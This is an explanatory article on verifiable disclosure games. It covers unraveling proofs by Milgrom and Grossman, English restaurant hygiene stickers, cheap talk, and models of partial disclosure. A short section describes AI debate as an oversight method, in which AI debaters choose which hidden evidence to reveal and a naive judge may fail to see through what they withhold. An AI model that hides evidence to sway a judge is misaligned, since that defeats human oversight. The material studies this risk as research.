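# Verifiable disclosure games: why withheld evidence should come out, and why it stays hidden from naive receivers

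## Games in which a sender can hide evidence but not fake it

A verifiable disclosure game models communication between a sender, who has evidence, and a receiver, who has to make a decision. The sender can withhold any of the evidence but cannot fake it. Economists use these games to study sales pitches, court cases, regulation and company accounts, mostly to learn how much evidence senders reveal when no law requires them to. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) introduced one of the first such games, between a salesman and a buyer. Sanford Grossman published a closely related analysis of warranties and product quality the same year.

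Restaurant hygiene ratings are an everyday example of evidence that a sender can hide but not fake. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, local inspectors score food businesses from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"), and the score comes with a sticker for the window. Welsh law has required owners to display it since 2013, and Northern Irish law since 2016. Owners in England can choose whether to display it.

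The English owner is the *sender*, the informed party who chooses what to show. A diner at the door is the *receiver*, who sees what is in the window and then decides how much to spend. The *state* is the restaurant's rating, which the sender knows and the receiver would like to know. The *message* is whatever the owner puts in the window, which may be nothing. Each player's *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. The owner's payoff rises with the diner's spending, whatever the rating. The diner's payoff also depends on the rating, because she wants to spend freely in a clean restaurant and little or nothing in a dirty one.

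Late in 2025 the UK's Food Standards Agency, which launched the scheme, had mystery shoppers visit 1,336 businesses. They found a sticker on display at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. English businesses with good scores displayed them far more often: 81% of those with a 5 did so, compared with 51% of those with a 4, 29% of those with a 3, and one of the 20 with a 2 or less. A missing sticker in England therefore suggests a lower score, but it is far from proof. When the agency asked English businesses why they didn't display a sticker, 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put it and 18% said they had never received one. Diners can also look up the rating on the agency's website when no sticker is displayed.

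### What counts as verifiable evidence

Let x be the true state. A message is a set S of possible states, and sending it means claiming that x is in S. Evidence is *verifiable* when the sender can send any set that contains x and no others. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 5 and an owner's rating is 3. She can report {3}, which is exact, {3, 4, 5}, or "at least 3", which is vague but true, or {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which is the same as saying nothing. She cannot report {4, 5}, because it leaves out 3. The six possible ratings form 63 non-empty sets, and each owner can truthfully send the 32 that contain her rating.

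Milgrom's salesman has N pieces of data about his product, so x is a list of N numbers. He can report any closed set of such lists that includes the real one, so he can be as precise or as vague as he likes. Milgrom suggests that the salesman might be unable to lie because the buyer can watch a product demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

Under this rule, the messages a sender can send depend on the state she has observed, which is called her type. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) use the same rule in *From Design to Disclosure* and point out that only one type can send any given fully revealing message, while every type can send the fully concealing one. An exact report therefore proves the state. After a vague report, or none, the receiver has to work out which types would have chosen it, and this inference accounts for nearly all of the theory's difficulty.

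Many treatments use a simpler version in which the sender either reports x exactly or says nothing. In *Module 4* of a Duke University course, Jiang uses the example of a manager who is selling a firm and either discloses its true value or stays silent. This version drops claims such as "at least 3" but keeps the most important choice, which is whether to disclose. It also fits the restaurant example better, since a sticker shows one number. Jiang notes that the standard result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the market knows the manager always has the information. Milgrom acknowledges a similar assumption in his own model, where the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can tell when something is missing. A diner is roughly in that position if she knows that inspectors have scored every restaurant on the street.

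Real evidence seldom fully meets the definition. The Food Standards Agency also audited 413 English businesses it knew were rated 0, 1 or 2. It found stickers at 71 of them, and only one sticker was valid. Most of these 71 businesses appeared to be showing the result of an earlier inspection. A restaurant that displays an old 5 when its current rating is 2 is making a false report, which the model rules out by assumption.

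### Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

*Cheap talk* is communication through costless claims that the receiver cannot check and that may be false. A handwritten sign promising a spotless kitchen is cheap talk, because an owner with a 0 can hang it as easily as an owner with a 5. In cheap talk, unlike with verifiable evidence, the set of available messages does not depend on the state (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT). Such claims can still carry information if the two sides' interests partly agree. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on the subject, Sobel and Crawford (1982) found that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges the state falls in. An adviser who wants a slightly higher figure than her client does may be believed when she says "low" or "high" but not when she gives an exact number. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*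 treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum, and the out-of-date stickers belong somewhere along it.

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to what will be revealed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must then report the full result. Everyone knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. It therefore incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts all of them, even though she knows how the investigation was designed and sees its full result. The prosecutor benefits because he fixed the design before he knew what the investigation would find. A sender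 in a disclosure game makes no such commitment and shows whatever suits her after seeing the evidence.

This kind of timing also matters in practice. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studies a voluntary grading scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a restaurant manager must decide before the inspection starts whether the county will post her letter grade. She may have a fair idea of how the inspection will go, but she does not yet have the grade. The disclosure model requires the sender to decide after seeing the result, as an English owner does.

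### AI debate

*AI debate* is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer, normally opposed to the other's. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each system is rewarded for winning at the other's expense, so training pushes both toward whatever persuades the judge. The proposers hope that honest argument will persuade the judge. They had human judges in mind, but researchers now also use AI models as judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

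Debaters usually know things that the judge does not, and they choose which of them to mention. In one common kind of experiment, they can read a passage that the judge cannot see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage over a single AI adviser shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from showing the judge hidden evidence. How the judge interprets evidence that stays hidden could then affect who wins. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which it does. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. They can say anything about the picture, but they cannot fake a pixel. Suppose Alice claims that a certain pixel is green. If that were false, Bob could reveal the pixel and win, so by not revealing it he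 in effect concedes the point. The argument works only if the judge draws that conclusion when Bob doesn't reveal the pixel. In a related experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used a judge trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it had not learned to account for why a debater would show one pixel and not another.

### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

Theorists predict what senders and receivers will do by looking for an equilibrium. A *strategy* in these games is a complete plan. The owner's strategy covers what to post at every possible rating, and the diner's covers how much to spend after every possible message, including messages she never expects to see. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

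Nash equilibrium allows some odd outcomes, including one in which no owner reveals a rating. Suppose that the six ratings are equally common and that a diner likes to spend £10 for each point of rating she expects. The average rating is 2.5, so with no information she spends £25. Now suppose she plans to spend £25 whatever the window shows. No owner gains by posting a rating, even a 5, so every window can stay blank. The diner then learns nothing, and £25 is the right amount to spend. Neither side can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Milgrom finds the same thing in his sales game, where the salesman makes only empty reports and the buyer ignores them, ordering the quantity that suits an average product.

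If an owner did post a 5, the diner would not want to keep her vow to spend £25, because she would have proof of a very clean kitchen and would want to spend £50. Her plan does her no harm only because no owner ever posts a 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains, Nash equilibrium is insensitive to what happens "off the path of play", meaning in situations that never arise if everyone follows the plan.

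Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed a stricter test. In a *sequential equilibrium*, every decision must be the player's best choice for the rest of the game, given what she believes when she makes it, including decisions the players never expect to face. The theorist must therefore specify what each player would believe in every situation, even those no one expects.

Milgrom adapts the idea to his sales game. Let θ be the product's quality, p its price and q the quantity the buyer orders. The buyer's payoff is θF(q) − pq, where F is an increasing function that flattens out as q grows, so she orders more when she expects higher quality. The salesman earns a commission that rises with q. Write r(x) for the report he makes when his data are x, b(S) for the quantity she orders after report S, and c(S) for what she concludes from it, which has to be some part of S. An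 equilibrium meets three conditions:

1. For every possible report S, the order b(S) maximizes the buyer's expected payoff, given that x lies in c(S).
2. For every x, the salesman's report r(x) brings the largest order among all the reports that contain x.
3. For every report that the salesman actually makes in some state, c(S) is exactly the set of states in which he makes it.

A Nash equilibrium meets the second and third conditions, but it meets the first only for reports that the salesman actually makes. Requiring a sensible response to *every* possible report rules out the vow, because when the salesman reports {x}, the buyer can conclude only x and must order accordingly. In the restaurant version, a posted 5 must bring in £50, so an owner with a 5 will not settle for £25.

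This step requires verifiable evidence. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver acts on her prior beliefs, and that this equilibrium passes a close relative of the Kreps and Wilson test. A diner is right to ignore a sign about a spotless kitchen if she thinks any owner would hang one up, but she cannot reasonably ignore a genuine hygiene rating of 5.

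The test is less informative about a blank window. An owner with any rating can leave the window blank, so the diner has to draw her conclusion from which owners she thinks stay silent, and a naive receiver can get this wrong. The conclusion also changes as owners change what they do. Once every owner with a 5 has posted it, the restaurants with blank windows average 2 instead of 2.5, and on that evidence £25 is too much to spend at any of them.

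## The unraveling argument, step by step

Once diners cut their spending at places with blank windows to £20, owners with a 4 or a 3 do better by posting their ratings too. That lowers the average rating behind the remaining blank windows, so diners cut their spending again. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

In a smaller game, the sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns £1 for every point of the guess, so he wants a high guess whatever the number is. The receiver loses the square of her error, so her best guess is the average of the numbers she thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is.

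If every sender stays silent, the receiver's best guess is 3. A sender with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by showing it, while a sender with a 3 earns £3 either way. Once the senders with a 4 or a 5 have shown their numbers, silence can come only from those with a 1, a 2 or a 3, and the best guess drops to 2. The table shows the steps through to the end.

| Receiver's guess after silence | Senders who now gain by disclosing | Senders still silent |
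|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | none | 1 |

The theory assumes that both players work through these rounds in their heads before the sender does anything. A sender with a 1 earns £1 whether or not he reveals his number, so he may well stay silent, but the receiver then infers the number and guesses 1.

A shorter argument confirms the end point. Let h be the highest number that senders hide. If senders with some lower number also stay silent, the receiver's guess after silence is an average below h, so a sender with h would gain by showing it. At most one number can therefore stay hidden, and it has to be 1. If only senders with a 3 were silent, for example, the receiver would guess 3 after silence, and senders with a 1 or 2 would want to stay silent too. Even if senders with a 1 disclose, the receiver must still plan to guess 1 after silence,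 because any higher guess would tempt those senders to hide their number.

Jiang works through the argument for a manager whose firm is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The market's price for a silent firm starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4, then 1/8, as the better firms disclose. The price halves each time and never reaches 0, so no finite number of rounds completes the argument. Jiang instead asks where the process could stop. Suppose that firms worth more than v* disclose and the others stay silent. The market then prices a silent firm at the average of the values below v*, which is v*/2. A manager whose firm is worth exactly v* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so v* must equal v*/2, which is true only when v* is 0.

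### Milgrom's proof

Milgrom proves the result for his sales encounter without reasoning in rounds. He shows in Proposition 6 that in every sequential equilibrium the salesman uses a strategy of full disclosure, by which he means that the buyer orders exactly what she would have ordered after seeing all the data. The report itself can be vague. If a product only just meets a standard, a salesman who reports that it "meets or exceeds" the standard has disclosed fully, provided the buyer concludes that it only just meets it.

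In the notation of the previous section, x is the salesman's data, r(x) is his report, b(S) is the buyer's order after report S, and θ is the product's quality. The proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always report his data exactly. In equilibrium his actual report must do at least as well, so b(r(x)) is at least as large as b({x}). The buyer orders more only when she expects higher quality. The quality she expects after the actual report must therefore be at least what she would expect from the data themselves:

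E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x.

The left side is the average quality over all the cases in which the salesman would make that report, because the third equilibrium condition requires the buyer's conclusion to match what the salesman does.

Averaged over all the data he might have, both sides equal E[θ], the product's average quality before anyone has seen any data, because the average of group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. The left side is never smaller than the right, so if it were larger with any positive probability, its average would be larger too. The two sides are therefore equal except with probability zero, and the buyer orders as if she had seen the data.

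The number game shows why this works. When everyone is silent and the receiver guesses 3, a sender with a 1 is overrated by two points and a sender with a 2 by one, while a sender with a 5 is underrated by two and a sender with a 4 by one. A receiver who is right on average can overrate some senders only by underrating others. Here an underrated sender can always show his evidence, so no sender can stay overrated.

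Milgrom adds that the buyer in such an equilibrium assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. After a report S, she concludes that the data lie in whichever part of S has the lowest expected quality. This *skeptical inference* requires a worst case. If some report has no least favourable reading, because the data could always have been a little worse, the game has no sequential equilibrium. Milgrom mentions continuous data within a bounded range as one case that avoids this problem.

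### Earlier versions, apples and warranties

Parts of the argument are older than Milgrom's paper. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the average falls. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if sellers of above-average products can have their quality certified. He used examples from the labor market and found that certification "unravels from the top down". The mechanism resembles Akerlof's, except that the best sellers leave the anonymous pool by proving their quality and can keep selling.

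Two years later, *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980) examined disclosure by bidders for a company's shares. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalized the result to sellers of any product. Grossman's 1981 paper and Milgrom's cite each other's drafts. Milgrom writes that his proof is essentially Grossman's with a slightly different idea of equilibrium, and Grossman describes Milgrom's as a game-theoretic version of the same argument.

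Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. If he says nothing, they can conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". Grossman concentrates on a monopolist who will never meet his customers again, because such a seller has the strongest reason to mislead them. He regards the result as fairly obvious when many sellers compete.

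Grossman's proof has the same structure as Milgrom's but uses prices. Suppose the seller makes the same statement about a good product and a bad one. Buyers who can't tell which they are getting pay a price that makes the purchase just worthwhile on average. That price is less than the good product is worth, so its seller could get more by proving its quality. Grossman stresses that buyers can infer quality without any experience of this seller, by asking which kind of seller would profit from such a statement.

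Some qualities are too hard to describe or check directly, but their effects are easy to see. A seller may struggle to prove that a car is well built, for example, but anyone can tell whether it has broken down. For these cases Grossman derives a parallel result about warranties. Suppose a washing machine is worth £500 to a buyer if it works and £100 if it breaks. A full warranty pays her £400 after a breakdown, so she will pay up to £500 for the machine without knowing anything about its quality. At that price, after paying claims, a seller keeps an average of £460 per machine if 10% of them break and £300 if half do.

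Suppose a seller offers no warranty and a price of £370. If both kinds of seller are equally common, the machine is worth £380 on average, so a buyer who assumes average quality may be tempted if she doesn't much mind risk. But the good seller would give up £90 by making this offer, while the bad one would gain £70. The buyer should therefore conclude that the machine is bad and worth no more than £300 to her, and refuse. In Grossman's model, sellers of every quality offer the full warranty at the same price. Unlike the buyer of apples, the buyer never finds out how good the machine is, but the seller can't profit from her ignorance.

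This second result requires that buyers dislike risk and can't affect the chance of a breakdown. Grossman was surprised that full warranties are not more common, and remarked that he could not buy theft insurance from sellers of burglar alarms.

### What the argument assumes

Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, there is no case for a law compelling sellers to disclose. By the same reasoning, the Welsh law on hygiene stickers should be unnecessary. But in the Food Standards Agency's survey, 19% of English businesses with a rating of 5 showed no sticker, although they would be the first to post one if the argument held. So at least one of the argument's six premises must fail for them. Each premise supports a particular step.

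1. *The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.* Without this she can't mark silence down all the way, because a silent sender may have nothing to show, and a sender with a 1 can pass for one of those. Milgrom's model avoids this problem, and he left the harder case, where the buyer doesn't know how much data there is, for later work. The receiver also has to know what kind of evidence to expect. Grossman observes that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may have no idea what to ask about, and it is there that he sees a benefit in disclosure laws.

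2. *The evidence is verifiable.* If a sender with a 1 could also show a 5, the real 5s would have no way out of the silent pool and the chain would never start. Partial proof can take it only part of the way. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives the example of a job applicant whose degree proves that he is skilled but not whether he is a financial analyst or an accountant. Skilled applicants can separate themselves from unskilled ones. But in the best equilibrium some accountants ask for the finance job, which they prefer, and a firm that receives such a request can be only two-thirds sure that it is dealing with an analyst. Unreliable certificates are a more disputed case. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* answers an argument by De and Nabar that they prevent full unraveling, and finds that an equilibrium that fully separates good sellers from bad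 is possible after all once the model includes the buyers' decisions.

3. *Disclosure is free.* A cost does most damage to the last steps, where there is least to gain. When only the 1s and 2s are still silent, a sender with a 2 gains just 50p by showing it, so a fee of 60p would end the chain there. Grossman warns that his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly, and asks readers to treat his conclusion about the law with "extreme caution".

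4. *The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push her.* Otherwise she can't tell which reading of silence is the worst one. Suppose half of all senders want a high guess and half a low one, and the receiver can't tell them apart. The first group shows 4s and 5s and hides 1s and 2s, and the second group does the reverse. Silence is then as likely to come from a high number as from a low one, the receiver rightly guesses 3, and nobody gains by changing plans. The chain stops at its first row.

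5. *The receiver draws the skeptical inference.* If she goes on guessing 3 after silence, the 4s and 5s still disclose, but the 1s and 2s have no reason to follow. The step that fails is the fall in her guess from 3 to 2. Everything after it depends on that fall.

6. *The sender expects her to draw it.* A sender discloses a 2 only because he thinks silence would bring him less. If he wrongly believes that the receiver will guess 3, he stays silent, however skeptical she really is. Her skepticism then makes her wrong as well. Suppose that the 1s, 2s and 3s all keep quiet in the hope of a 3, and she guesses 1. The average number behind their silence is 2, so she would have done better to be less suspicious.

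The first four premises describe the situation and the last two describe the players' reasoning. Milgrom's three equilibrium conditions already contain the last two.

Wu later proved that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome when the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action from the receiver, and the receiver benefits less from each further increase in that action. This result covers more kinds of receiver than Milgrom's theorem. According to Wu, several earlier papers, beginning with one by Seidmann and Winter in 1997, extended the result to senders whose preferred action depends on the state, under stronger conditions. Other work looks only for conditions under which *some* equilibrium has full disclosure, which is a weaker result because the players might end up in a different equilibrium.

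The receiver also doesn't always have to watch the sender gather the evidence. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who investigates in secret and can misreport what she finds only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the receiver is as skeptical as possible about the sender's claims and learns everything she discovered.

### How much reasoning the chain requires

The proofs are short because they start from equilibrium, where each player already anticipates the other correctly. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, Li and Schipper (2020) count how many levels of reasoning players need to reach it. They start with weak assumptions and add one level of belief about the other player at a time. At each level, a player discards any plan that isn't a best response to some belief that gives at least some weight to every plan the other player has left.

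In their smallest game, a seller's product has quality 2 or 3. The seller can state the quality exactly or say "2 or 3", and the buyer does best by purchasing as many units as the quality. It unravels in three levels:

- At level 1, the buyer believes an exact report, because the seller can't lie. After "2 or 3" she might still buy either amount.
- At level 2, the seller realizes this. With a quality of 3 she says so, because "2 or 3" might sell only two units.
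- At level 3, the buyer realizes that a seller with a 3 would have said so. She takes "2 or 3" to mean 2.

At the third level, the buyer expects the seller to expect her to trust an exact report. With four possible qualities, a seller with the best product needs two levels, a seller with the second best needs four, and a seller with either of the two worst needs six. The buyer needs one level to interpret an exact report, three if the report names two qualities, five if it names three, and seven if it names all four, which amounts to silence. By the same method, in the game with numbers from 1 to 5, a sender with a 2 needs eight levels and a receiver who hears nothing needs nine.

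The table had fewer steps because it assumed a starting guess of 3 after silence, so the 4s and 5s disclosed together. Li and Schipper don't assume a starting guess. A sender with a 4 might initially hope for a guess above 4, so only the 5s disclose at first, and the 4s follow once the receiver has ruled out the 5s.

Unraveling depends on the requirement that players give some weight to every remaining possibility. Suppose a sender with a 5 were certain that the receiver would interpret silence as a 5. He would lose nothing by staying silent, and if the 5s did stay silent, the receiver could be right to interpret silence that way. A small doubt is enough to make the sender show his number, since showing it guarantees the highest possible guess. Ordinary rationality allows such certainty, and Li and Schipper point out that solution concepts without some form of caution do not single out full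 disclosure. The skepticism in the theorem is therefore an assumption about how the players think, beyond the assumption that each does the best she can given her beliefs.

Whether people reason this far has to be tested by experiment. Li and Schipper note that earlier experiments, which used other games and counted levels of reasoning differently, rarely found more than four levels. Their own participants often behaved in ways consistent with higher levels.

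A receiver can avoid most of this work by following a simple rule: assume the worst about anything missing. The sender has no such shortcut, because his best choice depends on whether the receiver follows that rule. This hardly matters to a sender with a 5, since no guess can beat the one he gets by disclosing. A sender with a 2 gains from disclosing only if the receiver would otherwise guess below 2. Before he discloses, he has to believe the receiver has already worked out that senders with a 3, 4 or 5 would have disclosed.

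## Silence that a rational receiver cannot see through

Unraveling can also fail when both players reason perfectly, so hidden evidence doesn't prove that the receiver was naive. Milgrom's proof works because a sender whom the receiver underrates can always show his evidence, and gains by doing so. If some underrated senders have no evidence, or would gain nothing by showing it, they stay silent. Senders with bad news can then hide among them, and the receiver no longer has reason to assume the worst about a silent sender.

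### Senders with nothing to show

A manager may keep quiet because he has bad news or because he has no news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hesitate to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything, and a manager who hasn't can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure. The English restaurant owners who say they never received a sticker are in a similar position.

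Suppose the state is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender learns it with probability q. As in the number game, the receiver guesses the average of the states she thinks possible, and the sender wants a high guess. Let t be her guess after silence. An informed sender shows any state above t and hides any state below it, while an uninformed sender has to stay silent. Silence therefore comes from two groups:

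- uninformed senders, who make up a share 1 − q of all senders and whose state is 1/2 on average
- informed senders with a state below t, who make up a share qt and whose state is t/2 on average

In equilibrium, the guess t equals the average over both groups:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0.

When q is 1/2, this becomes t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. An informed sender hides any state below that.

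Out of 100 such senders, about 50 know nothing, 21 hide bad news and 29 disclose. The receiver guesses 0.414 for all 71 who stay silent. On average she overrates the 21 hiders by about 0.21 and underrates the 50 uninformed senders by about 0.09. In the unraveling argument, underrated senders would come forward, but these have no evidence to disclose, so the receiver can't tell the hiders from them. The effect fades slowly as q rises. The guess after silence is 0.333 when three in four senders are informed, 0.240 when nine in ten are, and 0.091 when 99 in 100 are. Even in that last case, informed senders still hide the lowest 9% of states.

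Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford course lecture, that the game has only one equilibrium and that the cut-off always lies below the average state. No other disclosure plan for the informed senders would lead to a lower guess after silence, so the receiver is as suspicious as she can be without being wrong on average.

Smith also shows that if the state is normally distributed, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the distribution's mean or spread. Investors expect better news from a firm they know to be profitable, so its cut-off for disclosing is higher too. In this model, profitable firms therefore don't disclose more if investors already know which firms are profitable, although some empirical researchers argue that profitable firms do disclose more.

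Investors sometimes discover later that a manager was hiding something. According to Jung and Kwon, when investors learn of bad news from another source, the manager may release his own information to show that things are less bad than they fear, which reveals that he had it all along.

Smith thinks this model suits drug companies, because outsiders don't know when trial results will arrive. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm nearly always knows something about its own earnings. Managers also announce bad news more often than such models predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

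### Receivers who expect more evidence

The receiver becomes more skeptical as q rises, because a silent sender is then more likely to be hiding something. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) extends this result to much more complicated kinds of evidence. For example, a prosecutor might have DNA results, witness statements, both or neither, so it isn't obvious what it means for a juror to expect "more evidence".

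Rappoport's definition uses pairs of prosecutors in which one could pass for the other by withholding evidence. Juror Ann expects more evidence than juror Beth if, for every such pair, Ann gives at least as high odds as Beth does that she is facing the prosecutor with more evidence rather than the other. Then no prosecutor does better with Ann than with Beth, whatever evidence he holds and whatever preferences the jurors share. The converse also holds when both jurors consider the same bodies of evidence possible, so if prosecutors never do better with Ann under any shared preferences, Ann must expect more evidence. A disclosure game can have several equilibria, and the theorem concerns the one that is best for the receiver.

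Rappoport uses the theorem to explain the "CSI effect". Shelton, Kim and Barak found in 2009 that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. If those jurors also expect prosecutors to have more forensic evidence, they will doubt the prosecution's case more when it is missing.

The theorem concerns what the receiver believes about the sender's evidence. If the sender actually has more evidence and the receiver knows it, the sender may still do better on average, because the extra evidence may be favorable.

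A juror can also be suspicious of good evidence. In one of Rappoport's examples, a crime took place between 8 and 11 in the morning. One possible witness was at the scene around 8. If she gives a statement, the prosecutor may also find a second witness, who was there around 11. If both saw the defendant commit the crime, their accounts conflict and the court throws the case out. A juror who hears only the first witness therefore suspects that the prosecutor might be hiding the second. In equilibrium, a prosecutor who has only that favourable witness does no better than one with no usable testimony.

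### When disclosure has a price

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, investors know that the manager has the evidence, but disclosing it costs him something. He may have to pay to verify it, or the disclosure may help his competitors.

Keep the state equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1, and let c be the cost of disclosure. Suppose the sender discloses only states of at least T. Hidden states then average T/2, which is what the receiver guesses after silence. A sender whose state is exactly T must be indifferent between the two options:

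T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With a cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth of senders therefore stay silent, and the receiver guesses 0.1 for all of them. Her guess is 0.08 too low for a sender with a state of 0.18, but disclosing would cost him 0.1. If the cost reaches 1/2, nobody discloses.

The receiver learns more from this kind of silence than from silence in Dye's model. She knows that the state is below 0.2, so her guess is wrong by at most 0.1. In Dye's model, the sender may be uninformed, so the state could be as high as 1 when he is silent.

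Smith points out that disclosure doesn't raise the receiver's guess on average, so senders as a group gain nothing from paying for it. When disclosure costs 0.1, four-fifths of senders disclose, at an average cost of 0.08 per sender. They would do better on average if they could all commit in advance never to disclose.

A common criticism of the model is that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news. News of a technical advance may lead competitors to produce less, which gives the firm another reason to disclose it. News of strong demand for a product that other firms can also make may draw those firms into the market. Smith cites 1990 work by Wagenhofer in which the firm discloses only moderate news in some equilibria, so silence can come from the best firms as well as the worst.

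Disclosure costs explain silence better than missing evidence does when outsiders know that the firm has the information. For example, firms often black out parts of contracts that they have to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and nobody doubts that they know what the contracts say.

### When there is room for only part of the evidence

A sender may have more good evidence than space to show it. Milgrom examines this case in Proposition 7, where the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. Better products tend to produce better data, and the pieces are independent of one another given the product's quality.

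Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer knows this, so she concludes that every hidden piece is no better than the worst one he showed. If he shows fewer than k pieces, she knows he could have shown more, so she assumes the worst about everything missing.

Suppose a product has five customer scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants to know their average. The salesman can show only two, and he shows 0.9 and 0.8. The other three could be anything up to 0.8, so she expects them to average 0.4 and estimates the overall average at 0.58. She makes the same estimate whether the hidden scores are all 0.7, which would make the true average 0.76, or all 0, which would make it 0.34. If they are all 0.7, the salesman could correct her estimate by showing all five scores, but the limit of two prevents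 him.

Her estimate also depends on how many scores the salesman left out. If he had chosen the same two from twenty, she would put the average at only 0.445.

Sometimes the receiver doesn't know how much evidence there is. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can drop the early weeks from the record, though he can't pick out good weeks from the middle. However long a record he shows, investors can't be sure it is complete.

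In the equilibria that Jiang studies, some managers start the record earlier than the point that gives the largest surplus of good weeks over bad, so they show bad weeks they could have hidden. If every manager with a losing record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more bad weeks than good would rather show his. These equilibria assume that investors take an unexpected record at face value, and that a manager shows everything if he can't do better by hiding some of it.

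### When the receiver's options remove the reason to disclose

The buyer in Milgrom's sales game can order a little more whenever she thinks a little better of the product, so the salesman always profits from improving her opinion. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2026, first circulated in 2022), Shishkin, Titova and Zhang study a receiver who has only a few options. Her best option still rises with the average state she expects, and the sender always wants her to choose a higher one.

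In their example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer purchases nothing if she expects a quality below 1/2, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and the product with an add-on if she expects 3/4 or more. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle. If he reveals every quality, he makes each kind of sale a quarter of the time and earns 0.375 on average. His best equilibrium groups the qualities like this:

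| Quality the seller reports | Average quality | What the buyer purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/4 | 1/8 | Nothing |
| Between 5/16 and 11/16 | 1/2 | The product alone |
| Either between 1/4 and 5/16 or between 11/16 and 1 | 3/4 | The bundle |

He now earns 0.5625 on average. The buyer understands exactly what he is doing. One in six of the bundles she buys contains a product with a quality below 5/16, but the average quality is just high enough to make the purchase worthwhile. She underrates the best products, but their sellers already sell her the bundle and would gain nothing more by proving its quality.

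An arrangement like this works only if the buyer is willing to make the intended purchase after each report and no seller gains by revealing his exact quality. Sellers in the middle group have no reason to reveal theirs, because even the best product in the group, at 11/16, falls short of the 3/4 needed to sell a bundle. If the product alone earned 0.6, the seller would like to extend this group up to 53/64. But a seller with a quality of 0.8 would then reveal it and sell a bundle, so in the seller's best equilibrium the group stops at 3/4.

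Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, and the buyer prefers it. The theory therefore allows both outcomes and others in between.

A receiver with more freedom can also remove the sender's reason to disclose. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues study receivers who set a price or offer a contract after seeing the message. In one case, the sender is a buyer who knows how much a product is worth to her, and the receiver is the only seller. If she proves that exact value, he charges her that amount and she gains nothing.

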